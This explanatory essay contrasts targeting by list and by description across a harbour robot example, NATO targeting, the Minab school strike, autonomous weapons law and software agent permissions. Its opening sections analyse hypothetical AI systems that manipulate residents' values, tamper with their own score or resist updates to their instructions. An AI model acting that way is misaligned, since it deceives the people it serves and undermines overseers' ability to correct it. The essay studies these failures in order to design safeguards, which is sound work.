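The office can also change its mind. Imagine a system that manages the bay for decades on behalf of the residents, who today want a clear seabed. Later they learn that young lobsters shelter in old pots, and they want some left in place. The designers can tell the system to promote what the residents value now, which fixes a list of values, or whatever they value at the time, which leaves a description. If $V_t(w_t)$ is how highly the residents at time $t$ rate the state of the bay $w_t$, the system maximises one of these sums:

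$$\sum_t V_0(w_t) \quad \text{(fixed)} \qquad\qquad \sum_t V_t(w_t) \quad \text{(changing)}$$

Fixing the values does not fix the things valued. "Safe water for anyone who swims here" covers swimmers who are not yet born.

Residents can read the fixed list before they agree to it, and the system gains nothing by persuading them to abandon it. But the list preserves their mistakes, so the system would go on clearing away lobster shelters. It would also have a reason to resist attempts to update its instructions, since an updated system would score worse on the original list.

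The description lets people learn, and it serves the residents who have to live with the result. Its weakness is that the system's actions partly determine $V_t$. Suppose clearing pots would score 60 out of 100 by any standard the residents now hold. A campaign to persuade them that the seabed doesn't matter would leave the bay at 10 by today's standard and 95 by the new one. The system would therefore choose clearing under the fixed goal but the campaign under the changing one. Under the changing goal, it could also raise its score by driving out the residents who are hardest to please.

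Forbidding the system to influence anyone would be too strict, because telling the residents about the lobsters influences them, and they would want to know. The designers could instead have the system aim for what the residents would come to value if they knew the facts and nobody steered them. That seems closer to what most people would want, but the system would have to estimate the result of a situation that never happens, and nobody could check that estimate by observation.

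A more practical compromise is to let the residents vote on new standards every five years and to score the system only on results within each period, using the standards in force when the period began. The system then gains nothing from influencing the next vote, but it also gains nothing from preventing harm that occurs after the period ends. The residents can reduce this problem by also scoring the state of the bay on the period's last day, though that misses damage that shows up later.

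### Changing what counts as a target

The persuasion campaign is a form of tampering because it changes what counts as success without changing the bay. The robot, or anyone else with something to gain, could tamper with orders about pots in the same way.

| Tampering | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Making an object fit the description | The robot cuts a buoy line, and the owner gives the pot up | Judge each pot by records from before the robot came near it |
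| Making a target stop fitting | The robot tows an abandoned pot just outside the bay | Have an inspector trace what became of each reported pot |
| Editing the list | A fisher adds a rival's pot | Let only the office change the list, and log every change |
| Altering an identifier | Somebody moves tag 7 to another pot | Use a mark that is hard to move, or check a second one |
| Altering the score | The robot's software records lifts that never happened | Keep the counting equipment out of the robot's reach |

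These safeguards cannot replace one another. Someone can still move a tag when the list is locked, or add numbers to an unlocked list even if the tag is perfect. The agent that renamed a colleague could have reached the wrong person without changing its instructions.

Locking the text of an order also protects a list more than a description. A locked list fixes which pots are targets, as long as the identifiers remain reliable, but a locked description fixes only the wording, so anyone who can cut a buoy line can still add a target. Judging pots by earlier records prevents this but misses pots that owners really do abandon later.

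The last row applies to lists and descriptions alike, and for a trained system it raises the same kind of problem as the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. "Get points" fits the training cases at least as well as "lift abandoned pots", and it fits better wherever the trainers rewarded a wrong lift by mistake. Moving the coin could separate it from the right-hand end, but no extra training case can separate points from whatever the trainers reward, because the points are the reward. A system won't necessarily learn to pursue points, and the CoinRun agent had no way to change its score directly. If a robot can change its score, more varied training is not enough, and the office has to control access to the counter.

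## Positive identification in military practice

In the crab-pot example, a diver decides on Monday which pots the robot may take, and on Tuesday the robot only has to find them. Armed forces divide much of their targeting in the same way. Staff officers decide in advance which objects a force may attack, and the attacking unit then has to establish that the object in front of it is one of them. Armed forces call this last step positive identification, or PID.

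### How a target gets onto the list

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sets out NATO's procedure, the joint targeting cycle, from the alliance's 2021 doctrine. When NATO already knows that a target exists and has time to plan, it uses deliberate targeting, which passes candidates through a series of filters. Suppose analysts find a fuel depot that supplies enemy patrol boats. It goes through these steps:

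1. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, approves broad sets of things that the force may consider, such as military supply and storage. If the depot belonged to none of these sets, the commander would have to ask the Council for approval.
2. Analysts record the depot's location, appearance and function, then assess how much the enemy depends on it. If the record meets the required standard, they put the depot on a list of candidates.
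3. Reviewers check whether the intelligence is accurate and up to date, and whether its sources are credible.
4. In the step called validation, reviewers ask whether the depot is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement, which are the force's own rules on using weapons.
5. Planners rank the depot against other validated targets, work out which weapons could destroy it, and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. If the depot is approved, it goes on a final list for the units that will attack.
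6. Before attacking, the unit uses its eyes, electronic sensors or other means to establish that the object is the validated depot.

The cycle produces five lists.

| List | What it means for the depot to be on it |
|---|---|
| Candidate Target List | Analysts have described it, but nobody has validated it |
| Joint Target List | It has passed validation |
| Restricted Target List | It has passed validation, but special limits apply to any attack |
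| No-Strike List | The force must not attack it |
| Joint Prioritized Target List | The force has approved it for attack and given it a rank |

So the cycle begins with descriptions and ends with a list. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015), which uses the 2008 edition of the doctrine, gives an example of each. "Enemy vehicles of a certain type" is a set the force has selected as a whole, while "enemy vehicle X at location Y" is a specific target that staff have developed and validated. Developing a target takes so much analysis that staff fully develop only the highest-priority ones.

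Unlike the other lists, the No-Strike List can't be treated as complete. A force still has to spare a school if nobody has added it to the list, whereas the depot's absence from the Joint Target List means that nobody has approved an attack on it.

### The right object and a lawful target

In Sari's account of NATO doctrine, PID answers one question, whether the object that the unit is about to attack is the validated target. There is also a second question, whether that object is a lawful target now. Let $v$ be the object that reviewers validated at time $t_0$, let $x$ be the object that the unit is about to attack at time $t$, and let $L(x,t)$ mean that $x$ is a lawful target at time $t$. The two questions are then whether

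$$x = v \quad \text{(right object)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad L(x,t) \quad \text{(lawful target now)}.$$

Validation is meant to establish $L(v,t_0)$. If PID then establishes that $x = v$, it follows only that $L(x,t_0)$, meaning the object was a lawful target when the reviewers looked at it. Concluding that it is still a lawful target also requires knowing that nothing relevant has changed since.

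The law makes this gap possible. According to Roorda, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If the enemy moves its fuel out of a depot and a charity then stores flour there, the building and its coordinates stay the same, but it may no longer be a military objective. Similarly, a force may attack an enemy soldier, but not the same man after he has surrendered.

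A lawful target may still be the wrong object. Suppose the crew finds a second fuel depot that the enemy also uses, two kilometres from the first. It belongs to the same lawful class, but the planners estimated the harm to civilians only around the first depot. If there are flats beside the second, attacking it with the same bomb could be unlawful because of the people in them.

| | Lawful target now | Not a lawful target now |
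|---|---|---|
| The validated object | The depot, still full of fuel | The depot, now full of flour |
| Some other object | A second depot, which nobody has assessed | The hospital at Kunduz |

Identifying the right depot and establishing what it holds require different evidence. Coordinates, an unbroken track or a distinctive roof can show that this is the right depot, but not what is inside. A sharper camera may not show that either, since the roof looks the same whether the depot holds fuel or flour. Somebody has to know who comes and goes or what the trucks deliver.

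The main rule on how sure an attacker must be is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari notes that the rule is also customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty. The rule sets a standard of effort and no percentage of certainty. If a recent satellite picture of the depot is available and there is time to look at it, an attacker who doesn't look has probably not met the standard, however confident the old file makes him. An attacker who has checked everything he could may be wrong about the target without having broken this rule.

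Sari divides the duty to verify into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the object's legal character, and establishing which particular object it is (individuation). The last two correspond to the two questions above. He argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object under attack, so it is not met until somebody or something has identified that person or object. Weapons law governs who must carry out the duty when a weapon selects its own target.

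### Targets that nobody listed

Many targets appear too late for the deliberate cycle. NATO handles these through dynamic targeting, a shorter process of finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, deciding on an attack, carrying it out, exploiting the result and assessing it. Sari describes three ways such a target can arise, which differ in how much remains to be established about the target at the time.

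| How the target comes up | What the force already has | What it still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| It was known, but nobody had detected or located it | A record of the object | That this is the object in the record |
| Staff had identified it, but had not selected it for attack | A record, perhaps incomplete | That this is the object, and that an attack is lawful and worthwhile |
| Nobody expected it | At most a description of the kind of target | That this object is a lawful target |

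In the third case, the question of whether an object is the validated one has no answer at first, because nobody has validated any object. It has an answer once somebody assesses a target. Suppose an analyst watches people load rockets onto a truck and an officer approves an attack on it. Ten minutes later, the crew has to know that the truck in its sights is the one the analyst watched. The approval has created a list with one entry, and the identifier is the track. If the truck passes under a bridge and the crew picks up a different truck on the far side, which may be carrying harmless cargo, the crew has made an identity switch, an error that also occurs in tracking software.

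Approving a description does not by itself authorise an attack on everything that fits it. Roorda writes that when a force has selected a type of enemy vehicle and one appears, staff must still collect more data on that vehicle and nominate it, and an authorised officer must approve the attack. He distinguishes this from combat engagement, in which a unit responds to an enemy attack and needs no approval for each shot. A soldier under fire selects targets by description alone, such as "whoever is shooting from that window".

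Dynamic targeting gives staff less time to examine the object, and American doctrine of 2018, which Sari quotes, accepts that they may describe such targets in less detail. But their information is recent. The analyst saw the rockets ten minutes ago, whereas the file on the fuel depot may be several years old. Staff are therefore more likely to misjudge a new object in a hurried look, but less likely to rely on outdated information. Which process is safer depends on how quickly the target can change and whether anyone rechecks the file.

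### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The research group Airwars reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

The most detailed account of the cause is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. American target data still listed the site as a facility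 of the Revolutionary Guard, the Iranian force whose navy used the base.

In 2019 an analyst detected changes at the site and logged them, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database for targeting. Middle East Eye, citing the New York Times, reports that officers at US Central Command, which ran the attack, worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that, according to CNN's sources, senior officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old target intelligence.

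If these accounts are right, the site was an outdated entry on the target list, and the missiles went where the planners had sent them. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission took the repeated hits as evidence that the school was the intended point of impact and that no missile had strayed. Anyone who checked only whether the site matched the list would have confirmed it as the target.

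This case resembles that of Ralph and Ortcutt. According to the Pentagon officials, the planners meant to hit this particular building, which was a school, but they thought it was a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission still found that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing of a substantial risk that it would hit a civilian object. The mission held that the failure to update the databases and confirm the building's status went beyond negligence and made the attack a war crime.

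The mission, which is not a court, applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" and drew on 73 interviews, satellite images, photographs, videos and expert advice. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. The Pentagon's own investigation could settle many of the claims that rest on unnamed officials, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials plan to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest.

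The listed site had also changed. It was one compound when analysts first identified it, but by 2017 a wall separated a base from a school. An entry for "the compound" could still be correct for the base but wrong for the school, so confirming that the Revolutionary Guard was still at Minab would not have been enough without checking the particular building at the aim point.

A pilot overhead might have seen children in the yard, but a cruise missile has no crew, so somebody would have had to notice the playground in pictures before launch.

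### Why nobody caught the old entry

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. According to the Los Angeles Times, the demand for such a large opening attack shortened the time available to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. This time they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders.

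A list that long needs regular checks even if its entries rarely change. Suppose that each year one site in a thousand changes from military to civilian use. If nobody has checked the entries for ten years, about ten of 1,000 targets will be civilian sites by the day of the attack. If somebody checked every entry within the past year, the expected number is at most one. The real rates for Iran are unknown.

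Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. It is not clear why, and Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the newspaper that the function has already caught some anomalies. The function might have caught the painted walls at Minab, but it could have used the analyst's 2019 note only if somebody had connected the two systems.

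The Pentagon also had teams to reduce harm to civilians. It had expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, when American forces misidentified their target and killed ten civilians. Before the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the teams, and the one at Central Command shrank from ten people to one. No one from the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them.

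One person reviewing 1,000 targets at ten minutes each would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Ten people could do it in 17 hours. It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school. But these reviews included mapping the civilians around a target. That information is directly relevant to whether a strike is lawful, and matching coordinates does not provide it.

### Named people and patterns of behaviour

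When the target is a person, the list order calls for a strike on somebody the attackers have named. The description order calls for a signature strike, an attack on people whose names the attackers don't know but whose behaviour matches a pattern.

The law of war does not require an attacker to know a target's name, so a named target is not necessarily better justified than a described one. As Roorda summarises it, a force may attack enemy combatants who are still able to fight, and civilians who have lost their protection by taking a direct part in the fighting. Both categories are descriptions. Soldiers have always shot at strangers because of their uniforms, which are also a kind of signature. A defender of signature strikes can argue that they apply the same rule to enemies who don't wear uniforms.

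A critic can reply that a uniform shows membership of an army, while many patterns of behaviour show much less. If a drone crew sees a man firing a mortar at troops, it is watching direct participation in hostilities, and knowing his name would add nothing. If it sees a man riding in a convoy with armed men, he may be a fighter, a driver, a hostage or a wedding guest. The pattern is then only evidence that he meets the legal description, just as weed on a pot is only evidence that the pot is abandoned.

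On this reasoning, the legality of a signature strike depends on whether the pattern is itself a ground for attack and, if not, on how often people who fit it turn out to be civilians. Neither the lack of a name nor a match with the pattern is enough to decide it. An attacker who has never measured how often those people are civilians will find it hard to show that everyone killed was a lawful target, and if he counts every dead man who fitted the pattern as a fighter, he will never discover an error.

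A name does not establish legal status either. The attackers may find the man on their list but be wrong about what he does, or he may have left the armed group since they listed him. But other people can check a name. A second analyst can look up the man's history, and an informant can report that he is now a shopkeeper. If either finds a mistake, staff can remove only that entry, whereas they can correct a mistake in a pattern only by changing the rule for everybody.

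### From a score to a list of names

Software can turn a pattern into a list of named targets. It scores each person on how closely their phone records, movements or contacts resemble those of known fighters, and lists everyone above a threshold. The later steps then look like ordinary deliberate targeting, since each numbered entry names a person to find.

Suppose a town has 100,000 residents, of whom 1,000 are fighters. The software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and only 1 per cent of everybody else.

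| | Number in the town | Flagged by the software | Still listed after a second, independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,000 | 900 | 810 |
| Other residents | 99,000 | 990 | about 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,890 | about 820 |

After the first check, 52 per cent of the names on the list belong to people who are not fighters. Positive identification in the narrow sense cannot reduce this figure, because the error occurred when the software wrote the list. Even if the attackers have a photograph and a fingerprint for every entry and always find the listed person, more than half of the people they find will not be fighters. False alerts on a police watchlist are a different error, in which the software mistakes an unlisted passer-by for somebody on the list.

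The last column shows what a second check could do if it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent. It removes nearly all the wrong names, but also 90 more fighters. However, two sources that depend on the same phone may be hardly better than one. If a fighter gives his phone to his brother, for example, the call records and the location data will both point to the brother.

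Israel's Habsora system reportedly makes checks of this kind. Drawing on published accounts, Sari writes that it compares telephone, image and location data and can confirm, for example, that a flagged phone number is at a particular address. This helps to find the phone but does not establish who is holding it, whether that person is a fighter or who else lives at the address. Habsora passes its results to human analysts, so the outcome depends on what they check. If they confirm only that the phone and the address match, they repeat the software's comparison.

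Sari points out that some steps of the targeting cycle are easier to automate than others. Software is good at discovering possible targets, because that involves comparing large amounts of data. It is less suited to quality control, because assessing whether a report is credible usually takes human judgement. Automation can therefore lengthen a list much faster than staff can check it. If software proposes 100 targets a day where analysts used to propose ten, and the same reviewers work the same eight hours, the time available to review each target falls from 48 minutes to less than five.

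## Specific targets and target categories in weapons law and policy

Habsora proposes targets, but a person still decides whether to attack them. An autonomous weapon attacks without that decision, so anyone writing rules for such weapons must specify how much a person has to decide beforehand for a weapon not to count as autonomous. Under both the American definition and the latest Geneva one, the answer depends on whether a person picked out particular targets or described a kind of target, a distinction much like the one between the harbour office's two orders.

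Under Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This definition is from the January 2023 version, which Sari was still citing in August 2026. A semi-autonomous system is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a target selected only by software would not meet this condition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) classifies certain "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because they guide themselves to targets that a person has identified. The directive applies to both kinds of system (CNAS, annotated edition, 2023).

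The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, puts more weight on what triggers the strike. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or that have a target profile representing people. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British weapons campaign group Article 36, defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. The profile is a target description that sensors can test. For a tank, it might combine a size, a shape and a hot engine, and anything with all three will trigger the weapon, whether or not its user knew the object existed.

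A landmine also acts on whatever triggers it, but the Geneva talks exclude mines. Sari explains that another part of the same treaty already covers them, and that a mine reacts to pressure or contact without choosing between possible targets. A weapon therefore needs more than an open-ended set of targets to count as autonomous.

### How the Geneva wording changed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on a text about lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Every draft in the table describes a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The drafts differ on how much a person can decide in advance before the weapon no longer fits that description.

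| Date | Wording on what people decide in advance |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | A system still counts if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)" |
| 5 March 2026 | It doesn't count if somebody "chooses the specific target(s) to be engaged by the system" |
| 5 June 2026 | It doesn't count if the personnel determine "the specific target or group of targets" |
| 4 September 2026 | "Specific group of targets" replaces "group of targets" |

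Under the December wording in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon system still counts as autonomous if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. People write the target profile of every such weapon, so without this sentence a government could have argued that a person had already identified the targets and that no weapon was autonomous. But some delegations worried that the text would now cover homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. The exclusion added in March addressed that concern, and the June text kept both sentences.

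The verb "identify" caused a related problem. Sari found at least five meanings of it in the Group's debates, including recognising the intended target, which a weapon with a list must do, and matching an object to a profile, which a weapon with a description must do. The chair dropped the verb in May 2025 and restored it in December. The delegations accepted the word without settling which of these two meanings it had, since the text left out a proposed definition under which a system identifies a target by scanning its surroundings and matching what it finds to a profile.

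In the final week, delegates disagreed about where to put the word "specific". The chair suggested "specific group of targets", while the ICRC and several states preferred "group of specific targets". According to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh said the chair's phrase could allow a system to identify individual targets within a broader category, whereas the alternative makes clear that a human has determined each one. South Korea thought "specific" was redundant in the alternative. Spain would accept adding "specific" only where the chair had put it.

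The chair kept his own word order but explained it before the Group adopted the paragraph. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he said the phrase means a grouping the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they identified. A system still counts as autonomous if people give it a category and it determines which objects in that category to engage. This explanation answers much of Bangladesh's objection, but it was only spoken, and a government could disregard it more easily than words in the text.

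The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the chair's statement to the meeting that the Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, put the number of countries at 128. The text is a non-binding working characterization. On 21 November, A News reported that the treaty's review conference had given a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately, as 163 states had urged in a United Nations committee the month before.

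### A convoy, a valley and a type of radar

To apply the chair's explanation, let $G$ be the set of objects that the personnel themselves picked out before the attack, and let $A$ be the set of objects that the weapon's instructions would allow it to attack. The personnel have determined a group if

$$A \subseteq G,$$

meaning that everything the weapon may attack is something they picked out. If any other object can get into $A$, they have given the weapon a category.

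Whether targets are a group or a category depends on whether someone has already found them, not on how many there are. A hundred radars that analysts have found and examined one by one are a group, while "the one radar of this type somewhere in the area" is a category if nobody has found that radar yet.

| Order | Could it hit something nobody picked out? | Group or category |
|---|---|---|
| These six trucks, which the crew can see and the weapon tracks | Only by mistake | Group |
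| Any truck on this stretch of road | Yes | Category |
| The eleven vehicles in this morning's picture, each of them checked | Only by mistake | Group |
| Every vehicle in the valley at noon, which nobody has looked at | Yes, all of them | Category, though no vehicle can join it after noon |
| Any vehicle in the valley before six | Yes | Category |
| All radars of one type within an area | Yes | Category |

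The first two orders may come from the same crew looking at the same convoy. Suppose the crew means to attack the six trucks, but the weapon can only fly to the road and attack trucks there. A grocer's lorry that has caught up with the convoy will fit the weapon's instructions. A lawyer who considers only the crew's intent would call the target a group, but the grocer's safety depends on the weapon's instructions. A government that relies on the exclusion should therefore have to show that the weapon can limit its attack to the group.

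The American Army Tactical Missile System shows how hard it can be to tell a specific target from a target category. According to CNAS (2021), the Army designed the missile to carry six guided submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of targets that an operator had selected. Each submunition would then search for and attack an armoured vehicle. This fits the American definition of semi-autonomous, and a tank company that the operator identified is close to the chair's example of a formation. But because the submunitions searched for armoured vehicles, they would keep to that company only if it was still there and no other armour was nearby.

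The fourth order shows the difference between the two phrases that the delegations argued about. The vehicles in the valley at noon are a definite set, which one could call a specific group. They aren't a group of specific targets, because nobody has determined any of them. On the chair's explanation, they probably aren't a specific group either, since the personnel have fixed a place and a time and left the vehicles to chance. This seems right, because an ambulance that happened to be in the valley at noon would be on the "list" without anybody having seen it.

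Time can also turn a group into a category. Suppose the valley always holds about eleven vehicles, each of which stays for an hour on average and leaves at random. An officer checks all eleven in a picture and sends a weapon that attacks any vehicle in the valley. If the weapon arrives $t$ hours after the picture, the expected share of vehicles there that the officer has never seen is

$$1 - e^{-t}.$$

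That is 15 per cent after ten minutes and 86 per cent after two hours. Ireland made this point in the final week, saying that the operator's assessment degrades as a system operates over more time and space. It supported a Brazilian proposal to tie the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack.

Some weapons could count as autonomous in one attack but not in another. The American HARM missile homes in on radar signals. If a pilot fires it at one known air-defence radar, a person has selected the target. Sari notes that if the pilot's settings let such a missile attack any radar of a given class within a search area, the weapon starts to select targets itself. The chair said that the Geneva characterization depends on what a system is capable of, not on the purpose of its design, yet the exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack. New Zealand wanted delegations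 to read the exclusion narrowly, so that it would not exempt such weapons from other safeguards.

### Can a "specific military objective" be a class?

Additional Protocol I, which long predates the Geneva talks, prohibits attacks that are not directed against a "specific" military objective. If a weapon may attack any radar of a certain type, it is unclear whether its user has directed the attack against a specific objective.

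One can argue that a class of targets is specific enough. On this view, the rule is aimed at people who fire into a town without caring what they hit, and a user who launches a weapon against one type of military radar has chosen the objective precisely, even if the choice covers several objects. The rule's history offers some support for this. A commentary on draft rules that the ICRC published in 1958 suggested that planners must make sure a target "belongs to a category of objective of generally recognised military importance".

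Sari draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. The 1958 draft also required that the objectives be "duly identified", and a 1973 commentary called for identification "in a given case". Officers who decide that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives still don't know whether the object in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

International courts have also considered the status of particular people and objects. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the defence tried to justify attacks by citing the character of the zones where they took place. The appeal judges held that the distinction between civilian and military has to be made case by case. In the Strugar case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence that enemy forces had been at the places hit and found none.

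These cases weigh heavily against treating everything in an area as a target. They offer less guidance on a weapon that examines each object before it strikes, because the gunners at Dubrovnik had no such weapon. They also do not settle whether a person must make the distinction or a machine may.

Whether an autonomous weapon is directed at a specific target may depend on when the attack begins. If the attack begins when the weapon dives at a radar, its target is a particular object, and there is no need to argue that a class can be specific. But if it began when someone launched the weapon an hour earlier, the weapon could only be directed at a class. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, and its disagreement with Sari about the duty to verify also concerns when the attack begins.

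### Verifying a target that nobody has picked yet

Sari argues that users cannot complete the duty to verify under Additional Protocol I when they activate a weapon that selects its own targets:

1. The duty concerns the particular person or object under attack, not the class it belongs to.
2. To fulfil it, somebody or something has to establish which object that is.
3. When the user activates the weapon, it has not yet selected an object.
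4. So part of the duty remains to be done after activation.
5. By then no human intervenes, so the weapon has to do that part.

Two existing weapons resemble the harbour office's two orders. According to Sari, a bomb that steers to coordinates, such as the American JDAM, cannot select targets. Harpy, an Israeli weapon that he analyses in detail, does not need advance intelligence on where its targets are. It circles over an area, listens for radar signals and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. It dives when it confirms a match, and aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The table applies Sari's four parts of the duty to both weapons.

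| Part of the duty | Bomb sent to a known fuel depot | Harpy sent into an area |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Analysts, before launch | The weapon, after launch |
| Judging its reliability | Reviewers, before launch | The weapon, at a confidence level that people set |
| Deciding the legal character | Reviewers decide that this depot is a military objective | People decide that active hostile radars are military objectives |
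| Establishing which object it is | Planners, when they fix the coordinates | The weapon, when it settles on one radar |

People finish every part before launching the bomb, although what they established may be out of date when it lands. With Harpy, they finish only the third part before launch, and only for the target class.

According to *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a shorter version of Sari's argument, the ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and that such determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Since no human intervenes after activation, the user must be satisfied when activating the weapon that every strike it might make, over the whole area and period, will be lawful. Because this is very demanding, the ICRC also proposes strict limits on target types, duration, area and situations of use.

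In symbols, the ICRC asks the user to establish before launch that

$$\forall x\,(\text{Strike}(x) \rightarrow \text{Lawful}(x)),$$

whereas Sari asks whether $\text{Lawful}(r)$ is true of the particular radar $r$ that the weapon attacks. The ICRC's user can know the general statement without knowing anything about $r$, just as most people believe that there are spies without suspecting anyone. If the user has good grounds for the general statement, it covers $r$ along with everything else. So premise 3 doesn't settle the matter alone. Sari also needs premise 1 in a strong form, on which no general statement can count as verifying a particular object.

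He has a good reply, because the ICRC itself endorses a study by the International Law Association that rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance, since this "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". The ICRC also holds that those responsible must keep gathering information during an attack, as far as feasible. If the attack begins at activation and nobody intervenes afterwards, only the weapon can gather that information.

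Sari's other main objection seems weaker. He argues that if humans must make every legal determination before activation, and the weapon can identify its target only after activation, then no autonomous weapon can be lawful. The ICRC doesn't want that conclusion, since it proposes banning only unpredictable weapons and those that target people. But it accepts that machines may do technical tasks, and it could say that Harpy's match is one, because people had already decided what a match means in law. Sari answers that every part of the duty mixes facts and law. For Harpy, this is partly a dispute about words, since both sides agree on what the weapon does.

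The dispute is more substantial when a match is weaker evidence of what the object is. SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon, learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and compares them with its camera images. Sari points out that such visual features are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. An error in these proxies is an error about whether the object is a military objective, so it is hard to call the decision merely technical.

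### Which categories are safe to hand over

It is easier to establish that everything in a category is a lawful target for some categories than for others. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, so one that is a lawful target at launch will nearly always still be one when the weapon arrives. Other objects are targets only because of how people are using them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers but went back to carrying passengers before the strike. A target profile for buses would match it during both uses.

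The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. Earlier drafts had such a restriction, but the July 2026 draft report did not. The ICRC asked the Group to put it back, along with the ban on profiles that represent people. A weapon that recognises soldiers might not recognise that one of them has surrendered or is wounded.

Even a perfect target category doesn't describe the target's surroundings. An attack on a radar may be lawful in a desert but unlawful beside a block of flats, where the harm to civilians could be out of proportion to the military advantage. On the ICRC's approach, the user would have to know before launch that an attack would not cause such disproportionate harm anywhere a radar might be found. That may be possible for an hour's flight over a small, empty area, but probably not for a large area with towns in it.

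Sari sees three ways to deal with the duties that arise after a weapon is activated. One is for the weapon to send what it has found to a person, who then decides. This slows the attack, and a weapon that needs a human decision before each strike no longer works autonomously. Another is to leave the judgement to the weapon, but he accepts that weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely thought to be beyond current systems.

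The third option is to program the weapon to abort an attack whenever the strike would require a judgement beyond its capabilities. This requires the least technology, but the weapon would be much less useful because it would have to abort wherever it predicted harm to civilians or civilian property. It would also have to detect what it is supposed to avoid. A weapon that senses only radar signals can detect that a radar has stopped transmitting, but not that there are flats next to it.

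## Permissions for software agents: held references and matching patterns

A rule that makes a weapon abort limits what it can attack, whatever its user ordered. Permissions similarly limit software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a file editor or an email account. A permission determines what an agent can act on, even if the agent misunderstands its orders. Permissions can be much broader than orders, as when Claude models with orders about fictional companies could reach the whole internet.

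Suppose a clerk at the harbour office asks an agent to tidy three files in a folder called notes: pots.txt, tides.txt and fees.txt. Her computer could open the three files itself and give the agent a reference to each, with no way to reach anything else. Or it could let the agent edit any file whose path matches `notes/*.txt`, where the asterisk stands for any run of characters. Both permissions cover the same files at the start, because the folder holds only those three, but they can cover different files once the folder's contents change.

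| Change during the task | Agent with three references | Agent with permission for `notes/*.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague saves salaries.txt in the folder | Cannot edit it | Can edit it |
| Somebody renames fees.txt to fees.old | Can still edit it | Can no longer edit it |
| Somebody deletes tides.txt and saves a different file under that name | Cannot edit the new file | Can edit the new file |
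| The harbour master signs off pots.txt, so nobody should change it | Can still edit it | Can still edit it |

The references work as a list of three targets and the pattern as a description. But the pattern describes only a file's path, which doesn't show whether the file is still a draft, so the pattern does no better than the references in the last row.

### References that nobody can make up

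Computer scientists call such a reference a capability. The idea goes back at least to the Supervisor, a 1966 design by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn for controlling what programs can do. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) set out a general version called the object-capability model and noted that the Supervisor already had all of the model's means of controlling access. In this model, a reference identifies an object, permits access to it and provides the means of access, and these three functions are inseparable.

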